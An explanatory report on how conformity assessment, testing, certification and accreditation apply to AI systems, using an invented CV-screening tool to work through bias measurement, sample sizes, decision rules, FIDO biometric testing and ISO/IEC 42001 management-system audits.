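# Conformity assessment for AI systems: how testing, inspection, certification and accreditation work, and what evidence supports them

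## What conformity assessment is and who checks whom

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets written requirements. A laboratory does it by measuring how hot a kettle's handle gets, an inspector by examining a lift shaft, and an auditor by reading a factory's maintenance records. Governments rely on the results when they decide what may go on sale, and buyers rely on them when they cannot check a product themselves. Trade depends on them too, because an exporter pays for a test only once if one country accepts another's test reports. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), maintain a common vocabulary for conformity assessment and rules for the organisations that carry it out. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020), the vocabulary grew out of a few terms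 for certifying traditional manufactured goods. Regulators and companies now apply it to AI systems.

Conformity assessment is the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", a definition that dates from the 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000. ISO reviewed and confirmed that edition in 2025, and ISO (2025) repeats the definition in a draft of the companion standard ISO/IEC 17067. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, and it may be as loose as "safe to use" or as tight as a number with a tolerance. The object assessed can be a product, process, dataset, design, claim, person or organisation. An assessment that shows a product failing its requirements is still a conformity assessment.

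With a hypothetical CV-screening tool, employers upload the applications for a vacancy, a machine-learning model scores each applicant, and a recruiter sees the twenty with the highest scores. "The tool treats women and men fairly" is a specified requirement, but a poor one, because two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts. ISO advises writing requirements as results with limits and tolerances. For this tool, the requirement might be a maximum gap between the share of women and the share of men who are shortlisted.

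### First, second and third parties

If the company that sells the CV screener checks its own product, the assessment is first-party. It stays first-party when the company hires a consultant who works on its behalf and under its control, so a review that a vendor advertises as external may still be first-party. An employer that tries out the screener before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the result. ISO also counts consumer organisations, and regulators that act to protect consumers, as second parties. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object being assessed. The definition allows the company under assessment to pay the third party, and it usually does.

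ISO uses the term "declaration" when a first party formally states that its product conforms, and "certification" when a third party makes the statement. It has no separate term for a statement made by a second party.

### The steps of an assessment

In November 2001 ISO's committee on conformity assessment, CASCO, adopted what it calls the functional approach, in which every assessment goes through the same functions in the same order, whatever is being assessed.

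Selection comes first and is mostly preparation. For the CV screener, the assessor would fix the software version, choose the vacancies and applications to sample, and ask the company for its documents. During determination, the assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection, audit or some other activity. Somebody then reviews whether the evidence was suitable and sufficient, and whether the assessor followed the agreed method. Next comes a decision on whether the evidence demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. ISO treats this decision as the "defining activity" of the whole process. If the object meets the requirements, the body issues a statement of conformity, such as a certificate or a mark. ISO calls issuing this statement attestation.

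A test report may include a pass or a fail, but that verdict applies only to the items the laboratory tested, whereas the statement of conformity issued in an attestation can cover the entire object. Suppose a laboratory runs version 3.2 of the CV screener on 5,000 applications. Its report covers only that version and those applications. A certificate for the product would also cover next month's applications, which nobody has tested. The assessor uses the review to draw a conclusion about the product from the sample, so the certificate can be no better than the reviewer's reasons for thinking that the sample represents the rest. Even then, ISO notes, the statement is not by itself a contractual or legal guarantee.

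A certificate may expire, after which the company has to start again. The alternative is surveillance, in which the assessment body repeats some or all of its checks to decide whether the certificate remains valid. ISO links the need for surveillance to objects that can change significantly over time, which includes a model that its developer retrains every few weeks. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 allows periodic checks and continuous ones, including automated monitoring. It advises making surveillance strong enough to counteract any incentive to let standards slip, but warns that a scheme with needlessly expensive surveillance may attract no users.

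### What each activity produces

In testing, a laboratory follows a set procedure to measure one or more characteristics of an object. ISO's *Conformity assessment* gives the example of a blood test. The laboratory reports a pass or fail only if it has a rule for deriving one from the measurement. The standard for testing laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025.

In an inspection, an inspector determines whether an item meets its requirements, partly by professional judgement. The item can be a design or a work procedure as well as a finished product. In March 2026, ISO published the third edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies (ISO, 2026). It sorts inspection bodies by independence into Type A and non-A, where the previous edition had three types. Accredited inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a guidance page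 from UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation body.

In validation, a company makes a claim about its product, and a body working under ISO/IEC 17029 examines the evidence and reaches a conclusion about the claim. In *AI Certification*, a paper from the German accreditation body DAkkS, Kuch and Kirmes name transparency, reliability and the level of explainability as claims that an AI provider might submit. As with testing, the conclusion is limited to the evidence that the body examined.

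An audit here means an examination of a management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and records an organisation uses to control its work. A body that works under ISO/IEC 17021-1 can issue a management-system certificate based on the audit's findings about the organisation. This certificate does not certify any individual product.

Product certification under ISO/IEC 17065 can draw on all of these activities. The certification body decides case by case which it needs, collects or commissions the results, reviews them and issues a certificate for the product as a whole.

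### What a scheme contains

A scheme, rather than any of the standards above, specifies what the CV screener has to achieve. It is the set of rules that describes the object being assessed, identifies the requirements and lays down how to assess them. ISO distinguishes a scheme from a method. A procedure for measuring shortlisting gaps is a method, and a laboratory can follow it perfectly even if nobody has decided how many applications to sample, who reviews the result, what gap is acceptable or how long a certificate lasts. A scheme specifies those things, and can also cover complaints and appeals, the grading of failures as minor or major, the time a company has to fix them, and the control of certificates and marks. A scheme's owner may be a government authority, a trade association or an assessment body.

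A scheme owner faces two choices that are awkward for AI. The first is how much detail to prescribe. General rules let a scheme cover many products, but two assessment bodies may then do very different work under the same name. More detail makes their results comparable, but it narrows the scheme and may hold back improvement. The second choice is how far a product may change before it needs a fresh assessment. This question comes up for a kettle when the manufacturer alters the design. The seller of the CV screener might retrain the model on last month's applications, or switch to a different underlying language model overnight, and the scheme needs a rule for both.

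ISO is revising ISO/IEC 17067, the guidance on schemes. The 2013 edition covers only product certification, while the new one extends to schemes of every kind. ISO lists the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase.

### Who checks the assessors

Anyone can print a certificate, so a certificate alone doesn't show that the body that issued it is competent. Accreditation is a third party's formal confirmation that an assessment body is competent, is impartial and operates consistently in a specific activity. The standard for accreditation bodies is ISO/IEC 17011. In the European Union, national bodies with public authority carry out accreditation. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system.

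CEN-CENELEC arranges the whole structure in five levels. For a company that wants a certificate for its AI management system, level 5 is ISO/IEC 42001, which contains the requirements for the object being assessed, the management system. Level 4 is ISO/IEC 42006, which contains detailed rules for assessing that kind of object. Level 3 is ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for the assessment body. Level 2 is the type of activity for which the body seeks accreditation, here the certification of management systems. Level 1 is ISO/IEC 17011, which binds the accreditation body. Only level 5 applies to the company; the other levels concern the assessment body that checks the company or the accreditation body that checks the assessment body.

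Kuch and Kirmes write that only an accredited third party may certify. ISO defines certification more broadly, as a third-party statement, and lets each scheme decide whether its assessment bodies need accreditation or can qualify in some other way. An AI product may therefore be certified by a body that no accreditation body has examined. The scope of an accreditation also matters. A laboratory accredited for testing electrical safety has not shown that it can measure bias in a ranking model.

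Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and the chain of checks ends there. Until the end of 2025, two international associations organised these evaluations. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran a recognition arrangement for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran one for certification, validation and verification. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both in a planned merger on 1 January 2026, as announced in its *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Global ACI runs a single multilateral recognition arrangement, still based on peer evaluation against ISO/IEC 17011, and accreditations from before the merger remain recognised.

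The old names will remain for a while. ILAC and IAF stopped operating on the day of the merger, but both still exist formally so that their marks can be protected, according to *Communication to Regulators about Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* (2026) from NATA, the Australian accreditation body. In August, NATA's *Key Updates on the Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* (2026) reported that Global ACI had paused the introduction of its replacement mark until it completes trademark registration. Members have also joined at different times. DAkkS, for example, became a full member and signatory only in September (Global ACI, 2026).

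The arrangement grants recognition separately for each activity. The Lithuanian signature sheet in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement* lists testing, calibration, inspection and several types of certification separately, each with its standard and a date. The German entry is similar and has no heading for AI. So when one signatory accepts another's accreditation of a testing laboratory, it accepts that the other body judges laboratories properly, which doesn't establish whether a sound test for AI bias exists.

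### Which activity fits which part of an AI system

An AI system is awkward to assess because its parts call for different kinds of checking. The first two columns below show how Kuch and Kirmes match each part to the activities that could apply to it. The third column adds what an assessor might look at in the invented CV screener.

| Part | Activity and standard | In the CV screener |
|---|---|---|
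| Organisation | Audit (ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI management systems) | Who approves a new model version; how staff handle complaints from rejected applicants |
| Dataset | Inspection (17020); testing (17025) | Where the past applications came from and who labelled them; the share of duplicates and missing entries |
| AI model | Inspection (17020); validation (17029); testing (17025) | Training records; the claim that scores are as reliable for nurses as for accountants; the gap in shortlisting rates |
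| Software for user interaction | Inspection (17020); testing (17025) | Whether a recruiter can override the ranking; whether each score appears beside the right applicant |
| Hardware | Inspection (17020); testing (17025) | The servers and their safeguards; whether scores stay the same on a different processor |
| Whole system | Certification (17065), with surveillance | All of the above together, and again after updates |

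Kuch and Kirmes conclude that the existing standards for assessment bodies are general enough to cover AI without additions. They expect the listed activities to give a fairly reliable answer for a rule-based system, whose workings an assessor can read, but not for a deep neural network. They argue that an assessor has to evaluate a deep neural network indirectly, by examining the developer's management system and monitoring the product in use. CEN-CENELEC describe a similar approach to medical software under the older European device rules, when assessors insisted on examining the maker's full quality system because nobody can test software exhaustively.

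Kuch and Kirmes argue reasonably from the generality of the standards, but they report no trial on an actual AI system. They also work for an accreditation body, which has an interest in the answer. They concede that the technical schemes and test methods the framework needs are mostly missing.

### A developer's evaluation and a reproducible assessment

Kuch and Kirmes see a "subtle yet recognizable distinction" between the testing that AI developers routinely do and conformity assessment. A developer picks a method that suits its own product and helps to improve it, but an assessment body needs a method that works across many products and that another competent body could repeat with a comparable result. This requires a measurand (a precisely defined quantity to measure), a standard procedure for measuring it, and a threshold.

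Whether a tool passes can depend on how the requirement measures the gap between groups. Suppose, with invented figures, that the CV screener processes 5,000 applications, half from women and half from men, and shortlists 450 women (18%) and 550 men (22%). If the requirement is a gap of no more than five percentage points, the tool passes, since the gap is four. If the requirement is that the lower rate be at least 85% of the higher, the tool fails, because 18 divided by 22 is about 82%. The developer could publish the first figure and a critic the second, and both would be correct. A second laboratory repeating the test would also need to know which applications were used and how many industries they came from. Kuch and Kirmes suggest that laboratories may need common reference datasets, possibly synthetic ones, for this reason.

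Reproducibility is separate from independence, though people often confuse the two. An outside auditor who invents a fairness measure for one client is independent, but nobody else has anything to check the result against. A developer's own laboratory can follow a published procedure exactly, and European product law allows accredited in-house bodies to test their own manufacturer's goods. Kuch and Kirmes found in 2024 that agreed measurands for bias and robustness in AI models did not yet exist, and hiring a third party does not supply them.

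## Laboratory testing: what a measured result can prove

A laboratory test starts from a measurand, the quantity to be measured. For the CV screener's fairness, it could be the gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men when version 3.2 ranks a named set of applications. If the version or the set of applications changes, the laboratory is measuring a different quantity.

### What an accredited test needs

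The laboratory also needs a validated method, meaning one shown to be fit for its purpose. To validate a method for measuring shortlisting gaps, it could build a dummy ranking tool with a known gap and check that the method measures that gap correctly. Chemists similarly check an instrument on a solution with a certified lead content. The reference datasets that Kuch and Kirmes propose would serve the same purpose as that solution, and laboratories could obtain them from producers working under ISO 17034, the standard for makers of reference materials.

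Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when another laboratory runs the test with its own staff and equipment. If a model that ranks job applications always gives the same application the same score, a test of that model will have excellent repeatability. Its reproducibility could still be poor if the second laboratory converts the CVs from PDF to text differently.

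No measurement is exact, so an accredited laboratory has to evaluate its measurement uncertainty, which it usually expresses as a range around the result. Trescal's *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017 & KS Q ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2024), for a calibration laboratory in Busan, uses the conventional range, which has a 95% probability of covering the true value. Calculating it usually means multiplying the standard uncertainty by a coverage factor of k = 2.

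The same convention works for the CV screener. In the invented test of 5,000 applications, the tool shortlisted 18% of 2,500 women and 22% of 2,500 men. Sampling alone gives the four-point gap a standard uncertainty of

√(0.18 × 0.82 / 2,500 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 2,500) ≈ 0.0113,

or 1.13 percentage points. Doubling that gives a gap of 4 ± 2.3 points. Other errors, such as applicants whose sex the dataset records wrongly, would widen the range.

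### Deciding near the threshold

If the requirement is a gap of no more than five points, the measured gap is below the limit, but the true gap could plausibly be as large as 6.3. A laboratory that reports a pass or fail under ISO/IEC 17025 therefore needs a decision rule that describes how it accounts for uncertainty.

Under simple acceptance, the laboratory compares the measured value directly with the limit, and the CV screener passes. Under a stricter rule with a guard band, the laboratory subtracts the uncertainty from the limit and passes only tools that measure 2.7 points or less, so the CV screener fails. A regulator that had to prove a violation might instead add the uncertainty to the limit and act only above 7.3 points. A result between 2.7 and 7.3 points would neither demonstrate conformity nor prove a breach.

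The decision rule determines who bears the risk of a wrong verdict. Simple acceptance leaves more of it with the applicants, and a guard band moves it to the vendor. The vendor can shrink the guard band by paying for a larger test, but this gets expensive. For a measured gap of four points to pass with the guard band, the laboratory would need about 25,500 applications, five times as many as before.

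### How many cases a claim needs

Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the laboratory submits pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's first name, and counts a failure whenever the tool shortlists one and rejects the other. The vendor wants to claim that the tool fails on fewer than 1% of such pairs. How many pairs does the laboratory have to test to support that claim?

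If the true failure rate is 1%, each pair has a 99% chance of causing no failure. The chance of seeing no failure in n independent pairs is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. To exclude a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, the laboratory needs that chance to be at most 5%:

(0.99)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07

To show with 95% confidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1%, the laboratory has to test 299 pairs and see no failures. The 95% describes the procedure, under which a tool that fails in 1% of cases or more would pass at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular tool's failure rate is below 1%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3, testers often use a shortcut called the rule of three, in which zero failures in n cases exclude rates above roughly 3/n. Excluding a rate of 0.01% takes 29,956 cases with no failures.

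If the vendor makes the claim separately for six occupations, the laboratory needs 299 pairs for each, or 1,794 in all. Splitting 299 pairs across the six would leave about 50 per occupation, and zero failures in 50 pairs would rule out only failure rates above roughly 6%.

A zero-failure test is also hard on good tools. A tool that fails in only 0.1% of cases, ten times better than required, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 pairs. The laboratory can allow one failure, but then it has to count both ways of passing:

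(0.99)^n + n × 0.01 × (0.99)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05

This gives n = 473. The longer test offers the same protection against bad tools and treats good ones more fairly.

| Failures allowed per group | Cases per group | Cases for six groups | Chance that a tool with a 0.1% failure rate passes in one group | Chance that it passes in all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 1,794 | 74% | 17% |
| 1 | 473 | 2,838 | 92% | 60% |
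| 2 | 628 | 3,768 | 97% | 85% |

The laboratory has to choose the row before it starts testing. If it plans for zero failures, sees one at pair 200 and then extends the test to 473 pairs, bad tools get a second chance to pass and the 5% no longer holds. Repeated testing during development causes the same problem.

### Where the cases come from

This arithmetic holds only if the laboratory draws its cases independently, and from the conditions in which people will use the product. If every pair comes from hospital vacancies, a law firm can learn very little from 299 clean results, and adding more hospital vacancies won't help.

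Test cases can be less independent than they appear. If a laboratory put thirty pairs of names on each of ten CVs, it would have 300 pairs but only ten work histories. Those ten may not include an unusual career, so the test could miss errors the tool makes on such careers. The test of 5,000 applications has a similar weakness. The tool shortlists twenty people per vacancy, so the 1,000 shortlisted applicants came from only 50 vacancies, and applicants for the same vacancy were competing for the same twenty places. The margin of ±2.3 points was calculated as if all 5,000 outcomes were independent, so the true uncertainty could be quite different. A laboratory would do better to calculate it from the variation between vacancies.

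### Biometrics, the mature case

Biometric systems recognise people by their face, fingerprint, iris or voice, often with machine learning, and laboratories have well-developed standards for testing them. Testing is easier because the system has the narrow task of deciding whether two samples come from the same person, and the laboratory knows the right answer because it recruited the people. The ISO/IEC 19795 series covers tests of how well a system matches people. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests with fakes, such as a photograph held up to the camera or a finger made of gelatine.

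*FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes signing in without passwords, turns these standards into two certification programmes. One covers the biometric component of a device such as a phone, and the other covers services that compare a selfie with the photo on an identity document. A false accept means the system takes one person for another, and a false reject means it fails to recognise the right person.

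| Level | People in the matching test | Limit on false accepts | Limit on false rejects | Limit on accepted fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component, 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% for each type |
| Component, 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% for each type |
| Component, 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each type |
| Component, 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% for each type |
| Selfie and document, 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% for each type, 4% overall |
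| Selfie and document, 2 | 100 | 0.033% | 7%, or 5% if the photo comes from the document's chip | 7% for each type, 4% overall |

One clause in the document contradicts these figures, giving component levels 1 and 1+ a false-accept limit of 1% and levels 2 and 2+ a limit of 0.01%. The sample sizes fit the table, though, since 25 people make only 300 pairs, far too few to support a claim of 0.01%.

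In the matching test, each person enrols and then tries ten times to be recognised, with changes in lighting, pose or finger pressure. The laboratory counts false rejects as they happen. It stores the samples and later compares each person's samples with everyone else's enrolment to count false accepts. The vendor chooses how close a match has to be, but the same setting must apply to both counts. Otherwise a vendor could use a lenient setting to reduce false rejects and a strict one to reduce false accepts.

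The decision rule for matching has a guard band because the system passes only if the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval for its error rate is below the limit. The laboratory estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws people at random from its test group, with replacement, recalculates the error rate, and repeats this at least 1,000 times. In a FIDO Alliance simulation of 245 people and 298,900 comparisons, the limit of 0.01% corresponds to about 30 false accepts, but a system could have at most about 23 and still pass. At 95% confidence, the maximum would be 17.

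When a test produces no errors, the laboratory uses a version of the rule of three. Since ln 0.2 is about −1.61, zero errors in N cases rule out error rates above 1.61/N with 80% confidence. The 245 people make 29,890 pairs, which gives 0.0054%, well under the limit. But those pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them. Bootstrapping partly accounts for this by resampling people, while the shortcut ignores it. The laboratory applies the shortcut more cautiously to false rejects. It counts 25 people as 25 cases, although they make 250 attempts in total, which gives 6.4%, just under the limit of 7%.

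For the tests with fakes, the laboratory chooses 14 types and makes one fake of each type for each of 15 people, 210 in total. It tries every fake ten times, so each type gets 150 attempts. The limit is 7%, so a system may accept up to ten of the 150. This rule has no guard band. Even if the attempts were independent, ten errors in 150 would be compatible with a true rate of about 11% at 95% confidence. The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well in advance, so the result covers only fakes that the vendor could prepare for.

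Other attacks get less scrutiny. In an injection attack, somebody bypasses the camera and feeds a deepfake video straight into the software. For selfie checks, the vendor has to document its protection against this, and the laboratory reads the documentation but doesn't have to attempt the attack.

A product's strongest performance figure may not come from the laboratory either. At component levels 1 and 2, the laboratory tests 25 people against a limit of 1%, and the vendor must also attest to a false-accept rate of 0.01% or better, based on its own test of at least 245 subjects. The laboratory reviews the vendor's report and checks it for consistency with its own results, so the 0.01% is a first-party claim reviewed by a third party.

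*FIDO Certified Products*, published by the FIDO Alliance, lists a certificate for iProov's face-verification software. The certificate gives the software version, the laboratory, an expiry date in January 2028 and the measured rates: 0.021% false accepts, 0.14% false rejects and 0.00% accepted fakes. These rates are far inside the limits for the product's level. If the laboratory made the standard 150 attempts with each type of fake, then by the rule of three, zero acceptances rule out only acceptance rates above roughly 2% for that type. The result provides no evidence about types of fake the laboratory did not make.

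The limits reflect what is feasible for vendors as well as the science. An early draft in 2017 capped false rejects at 3%, and the alliance relaxed this to 5% in 2020 and later added levels at 7%. It tightened the limit on fakes from 20% for most types to 7%, then added a less strict level at 15%. In Biometric Update's *Visions for future of digital identity verification converge around interoperability*, FIDO's director of certification, Paul Heim, calls certification a "balancing act" that also has to be feasible for vendors. This is a reasonable way to set a threshold, but passing then means that a product meets an industry's agreed standard, which may not be good enough for a particular buyer.

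The check on demographic groups is optional, covers only false rejects and requires at least 245 people. The false-reject rate must be below 6% in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, some with little more than 50 people. FIDO Alliance explains that it chose 6% so that chance alone would make a group look different less than 5% of the time. This protects vendors from false alarms, but protecting users from missed failures, as the 299-case test does, takes far more people per group. A pass on the FIDO check is therefore weak evidence that the groups fare equally well.

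FIDO accredits its own laboratories, separately from the national accreditation bodies, but a biometric laboratory can hold both kinds of accreditation. The French accreditation body COFRAC has accredited CLR Labs to ISO/IEC 17025. CLR Labs is the first biometric laboratory in Europe with such an accreditation from a European national body, according to a company announcement cited in Biometric Update's *CLR Labs wins ISO 17025 accreditation for biometrics testing across EU*.

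### Estimating age from a face

FIDO's test groups contain nobody under 18, so its certificates are no evidence of how well a system handles children's faces. This matters for age estimation, in which software estimates a person's age from a photo and a website uses the estimate to decide whom to admit. The laboratory can again know the right answer, this time from a birth certificate, but the difficulty is choosing which quantity to measure.

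Vendors of age-estimation software often quote the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimate is wrong. The operator of a website with a minimum age of 16 needs to know how often the software misjudges whether someone is at least 16. Suppose, with invented figures, that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years. The mean absolute error is then 1.6 years, but someone who has just turned 15 has a 31% chance of getting an estimate of 16 or more. Admitting only people whose estimate is at least 18 would cut that chance to about 7%, but it would also turn away 69% of people who have just turned 17, unless they can prove their age in another way.

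Australia's government commissioned a large trial of such products before its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British assessment body, ran the Age Assurance Technology Trial, which covered age estimation, document checks and parental controls. The trial's final report (2025) concluded that age assurance could work in Australia.

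For such a law, people within a year or two of 16 are the hardest to classify. A test group full of 30-year-olds would produce excellent overall accuracy but provide almost no evidence about the decision at 16. The laboratory therefore has to calculate a separate sample size for 15-year-olds, and it needs their parents' permission to recruit them.

### Why language models and agents are harder

A face matcher outputs yes or no, but a language model writes text that a person, or often another language model, has to judge as acceptable or not. That grader becomes part of the measuring instrument, so its errors affect the result. If the grader misses one failure in five, the laboratory needs 373 clean cases to support the claim that took 299 before. If it wrongly flags 1% of good answers, even a perfect system has only a 5% chance of completing 299 cases without a recorded failure.

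Language models also tend to choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. The definition of the measurand has to state whether the failure rate is per question or per answer. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but it doesn't replace asking 300 different questions. If 1% of questions reliably lead the model to a harmful answer, a set of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one of them, whereas a set of 299 has a 95% chance. FIDO's shortcut for false rejects avoids the mistake of treating repeats as separate cases when it counts people instead of attempts.

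The model may also have seen the test, because developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published test questions and their answers. A high score may then reflect memory, and the questions no longer resemble what users will ask. In biometrics, the FIDO Alliance bars laboratories from sharing test images with a vendor when they test its software in a separate environment. A laboratory that tests language models could also keep its questions secret, but this would make it harder for a second laboratory to repeat the test. As a compromise, the first laboratory could publish a procedure for writing new questions and keep its own questions private. The two laboratories would then have to show that their question sets are equally hard.

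Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as a web browser, are even harder to test. A small difference in an early step can change everything that follows, so two runs of the same task may have little in common. If the websites change between two tests, the second laboratory isn't repeating the first laboratory's test. It can use frozen copies of the websites, but then the test is less like actual use. And if each task takes hours, running 299 independent tasks is a lot of work.

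These problems make testing more expensive, but a laboratory can at least measure some of them. Bias and robustness pose a more basic problem because people disagree about what to measure and how much is acceptable. For robustness, someone has to decide which changes to the input count (typing errors, paraphrases, deliberate attacks) and how much the output may change in response. Kuch and Kirmes treat the measurand and the threshold as separate gaps, and want standardisation experts to settle the technical requirement before anyone writes the test procedure.

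Standards writers have been reluctant to fill the second gap. The AI Standards Hub lists an ISO/IEC guide to evaluating the quality of AI systems that states no exact metrics or thresholds, because they vary with the system. That is reasonable for a general guide, since a chatbot for recipes and one for medication need different limits, but it doesn't justify omitting them from a scheme for one kind of product. FIDO's history suggests that an industry can negotiate workable thresholds and revise them later. But everyone agrees on what a false accept is, whereas two sensible measures of bias can give opposite results for the same CV screener. Choosing between them partly means deciding what fairness requires, which more laboratory work won't settle.

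### Standards and accredited laboratories in 2026

ISO and IEC are writing a series of standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119. In November 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, the first part to appear (ISO, 2025). It explains how to apply the existing software testing series, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems, and how to choose test techniques according to risk. ETRI (2025), the South Korean research institute that led the work, presents it as the first standard to define AI test methods for the full life cycle, including data quality, model performance and bias. *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), by the Swiss testing company SGS, describes it more modestly as an overview that provides a basis for specialised guidance.

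The more specialised parts are at different stages:

| Part | Subject | Status in the 2025–26 listings |
|---|---|---|
| 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published in November 2025 |
| 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including formal methods and simulation | Second final draft, registered in February 2026 |
| 42119-7 | Red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses | Project registered in April 2025 |
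| 42119-8 | Quality of generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text | Working draft |

Part 3 is the closest to publication, and ISO (2026) describes it as guidance on processes. ISO (2025) says Part 7 will give guidance for red teaming any type of AI system and reporting the findings. Part 8 is the most directly relevant to language models. ISO says it will include requirements as well as guidance, and cover how to analyse and interpret results. Singapore has championed Part 8, and MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026) lists reproducibility and comparability among the aims of that part. Outside the series, a standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks was also still a draft in February, according to BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026).

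A common test process would let two laboratories compare how they planned and documented their work, but it would not by itself settle which measure of bias they should use. SGS words its claims carefully, offering "accredited" certification of AI management systems but describing its testing of AI systems only as "aligned with" ISO/IEC 42119.

Several organisations announced AI-related accreditations in 2026, but their scopes are narrower than the headlines suggest. In June the Polish research institute NASK announced an ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for its "ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility". The accredited tests cover the security of internet-connected consumer devices (NASK, *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation*, 2026). The same month, the American accreditation body ANAB (2026) accredited a laboratory run by the chipmaker NVIDIA for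 the safety of robots and other physical AI systems. The accreditation covers inspection under ISO/IEC 17020, not laboratory testing. DEKRA (2026) and BSI (2026) announced accreditations to assess biometric AI systems under European law. None of these accreditations covers laboratory tests of a language model for bias or robustness.

Two other programmes do cover firms that test generative AI, but their organisers set their own terms. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in August CREST, an industry body for cybersecurity firms, launched an accreditation for security testing of such systems. *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) reported that Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation planned to open its programme in the third quarter.

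AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out Singapore's criteria for accrediting firms that test AI systems. The foundation will check a firm's technical competence against guidelines such as the government's starter kit for testing applications built on language models. It will also consider the firm's finances, track record and business commitment to Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns customers that an accredited firm's assessment covers an agreed set of risks at the time of the test and doesn't extend to later changes in the system.

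## Auditing the organisation: certificates for AI management systems

A company can already get an accredited certificate for the way it manages AI, although accredited tests of a language model's bias or robustness are still hard to find. A third party certifies that the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. The standard is for organisations that develop, provide or use AI, so both the vendor of the CV screener and an employer that uses it could apply for a certificate.

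### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same structure as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), its requirements fill clauses 4 to 10 and follow a repeating cycle in which the company plans, acts, checks the results and improves. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A control is a measure for managing a risk, such as recording where training data came from.

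The vendor starts by defining the scope, meaning the activities and products that the management system covers. It might include the CV screener but leave out a chatbot it also sells. Management then adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities and sets its own objectives, such as keeping the gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men below five percentage points.

In the risk assessment, the vendor works out what could go wrong and how serious it would be. The impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. For this tool, the people affected are mainly the applicants it ranks too low. ISO/IEC 42005 is a separate standard on impact assessments.

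Once the vendor has decided how to treat each risk, it compares its controls with the 38 in the annex and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls that apply and gives reasons for leaving out the others. A vendor that trains its own model could hardly justify leaving out the controls on data, but an employer that only uses the tool might not need some of the controls on development. Two companies certified to the same standard may therefore have different controls.

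The vendor also has to monitor its results, audit itself at planned intervals and have top management review the management system. Suppose an internal audit finds that version 3.2 of the CV screener went live without its fairness check. Running the check now would be a correction, but the standard also requires corrective action, which removes the cause. The vendor might change its release software so that no version can go live until someone has recorded the result of its fairness check.

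### One certification from application to renewal

A certifier has to follow both ISO/IEC 17021-1 and the additional rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, combines the two in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist for certifiers that want accreditation.

In its application, the vendor describes the scope it wants, its sites, any outsourced processes and any consultants who helped build the management system. The certifier checks that it is competent to do the audit, and may decline the application. It must also make sure the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system. If the vendor includes its CV screener, for example, it must also include the labelling of the screener's training data, although it can leave out its chatbot.

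Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the vendor wants to withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it can't audit the management system properly without that material, the audit can't take place until the two sides agree on access.

The initial audit has two stages. Stage 1 is mainly a document review. The auditors read the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability to understand the system's design and judge whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. They report any concerns that could later become nonconformities, and the vendor gets time to deal with them.

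In stage 2, the main audit, the auditors find out whether the vendor does what its documents describe. They interview staff, watch them work and check records. An auditor might ask an engineer how a new version of the CV screener gets released, then pull the files for some past releases and look in each for the fairness check and the approver's signature.

The auditors see only a sample. Suppose the vendor has several hundred release records and one in ten lacks the fairness check. If an auditor draws 20 at random, there is roughly a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all 20 will include the check. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires "appropriate sampling" but sets no sample size or confidence level. It also requires the audit team to tell the client that sampling makes the result uncertain, and to include a disclaimer about this in the report.

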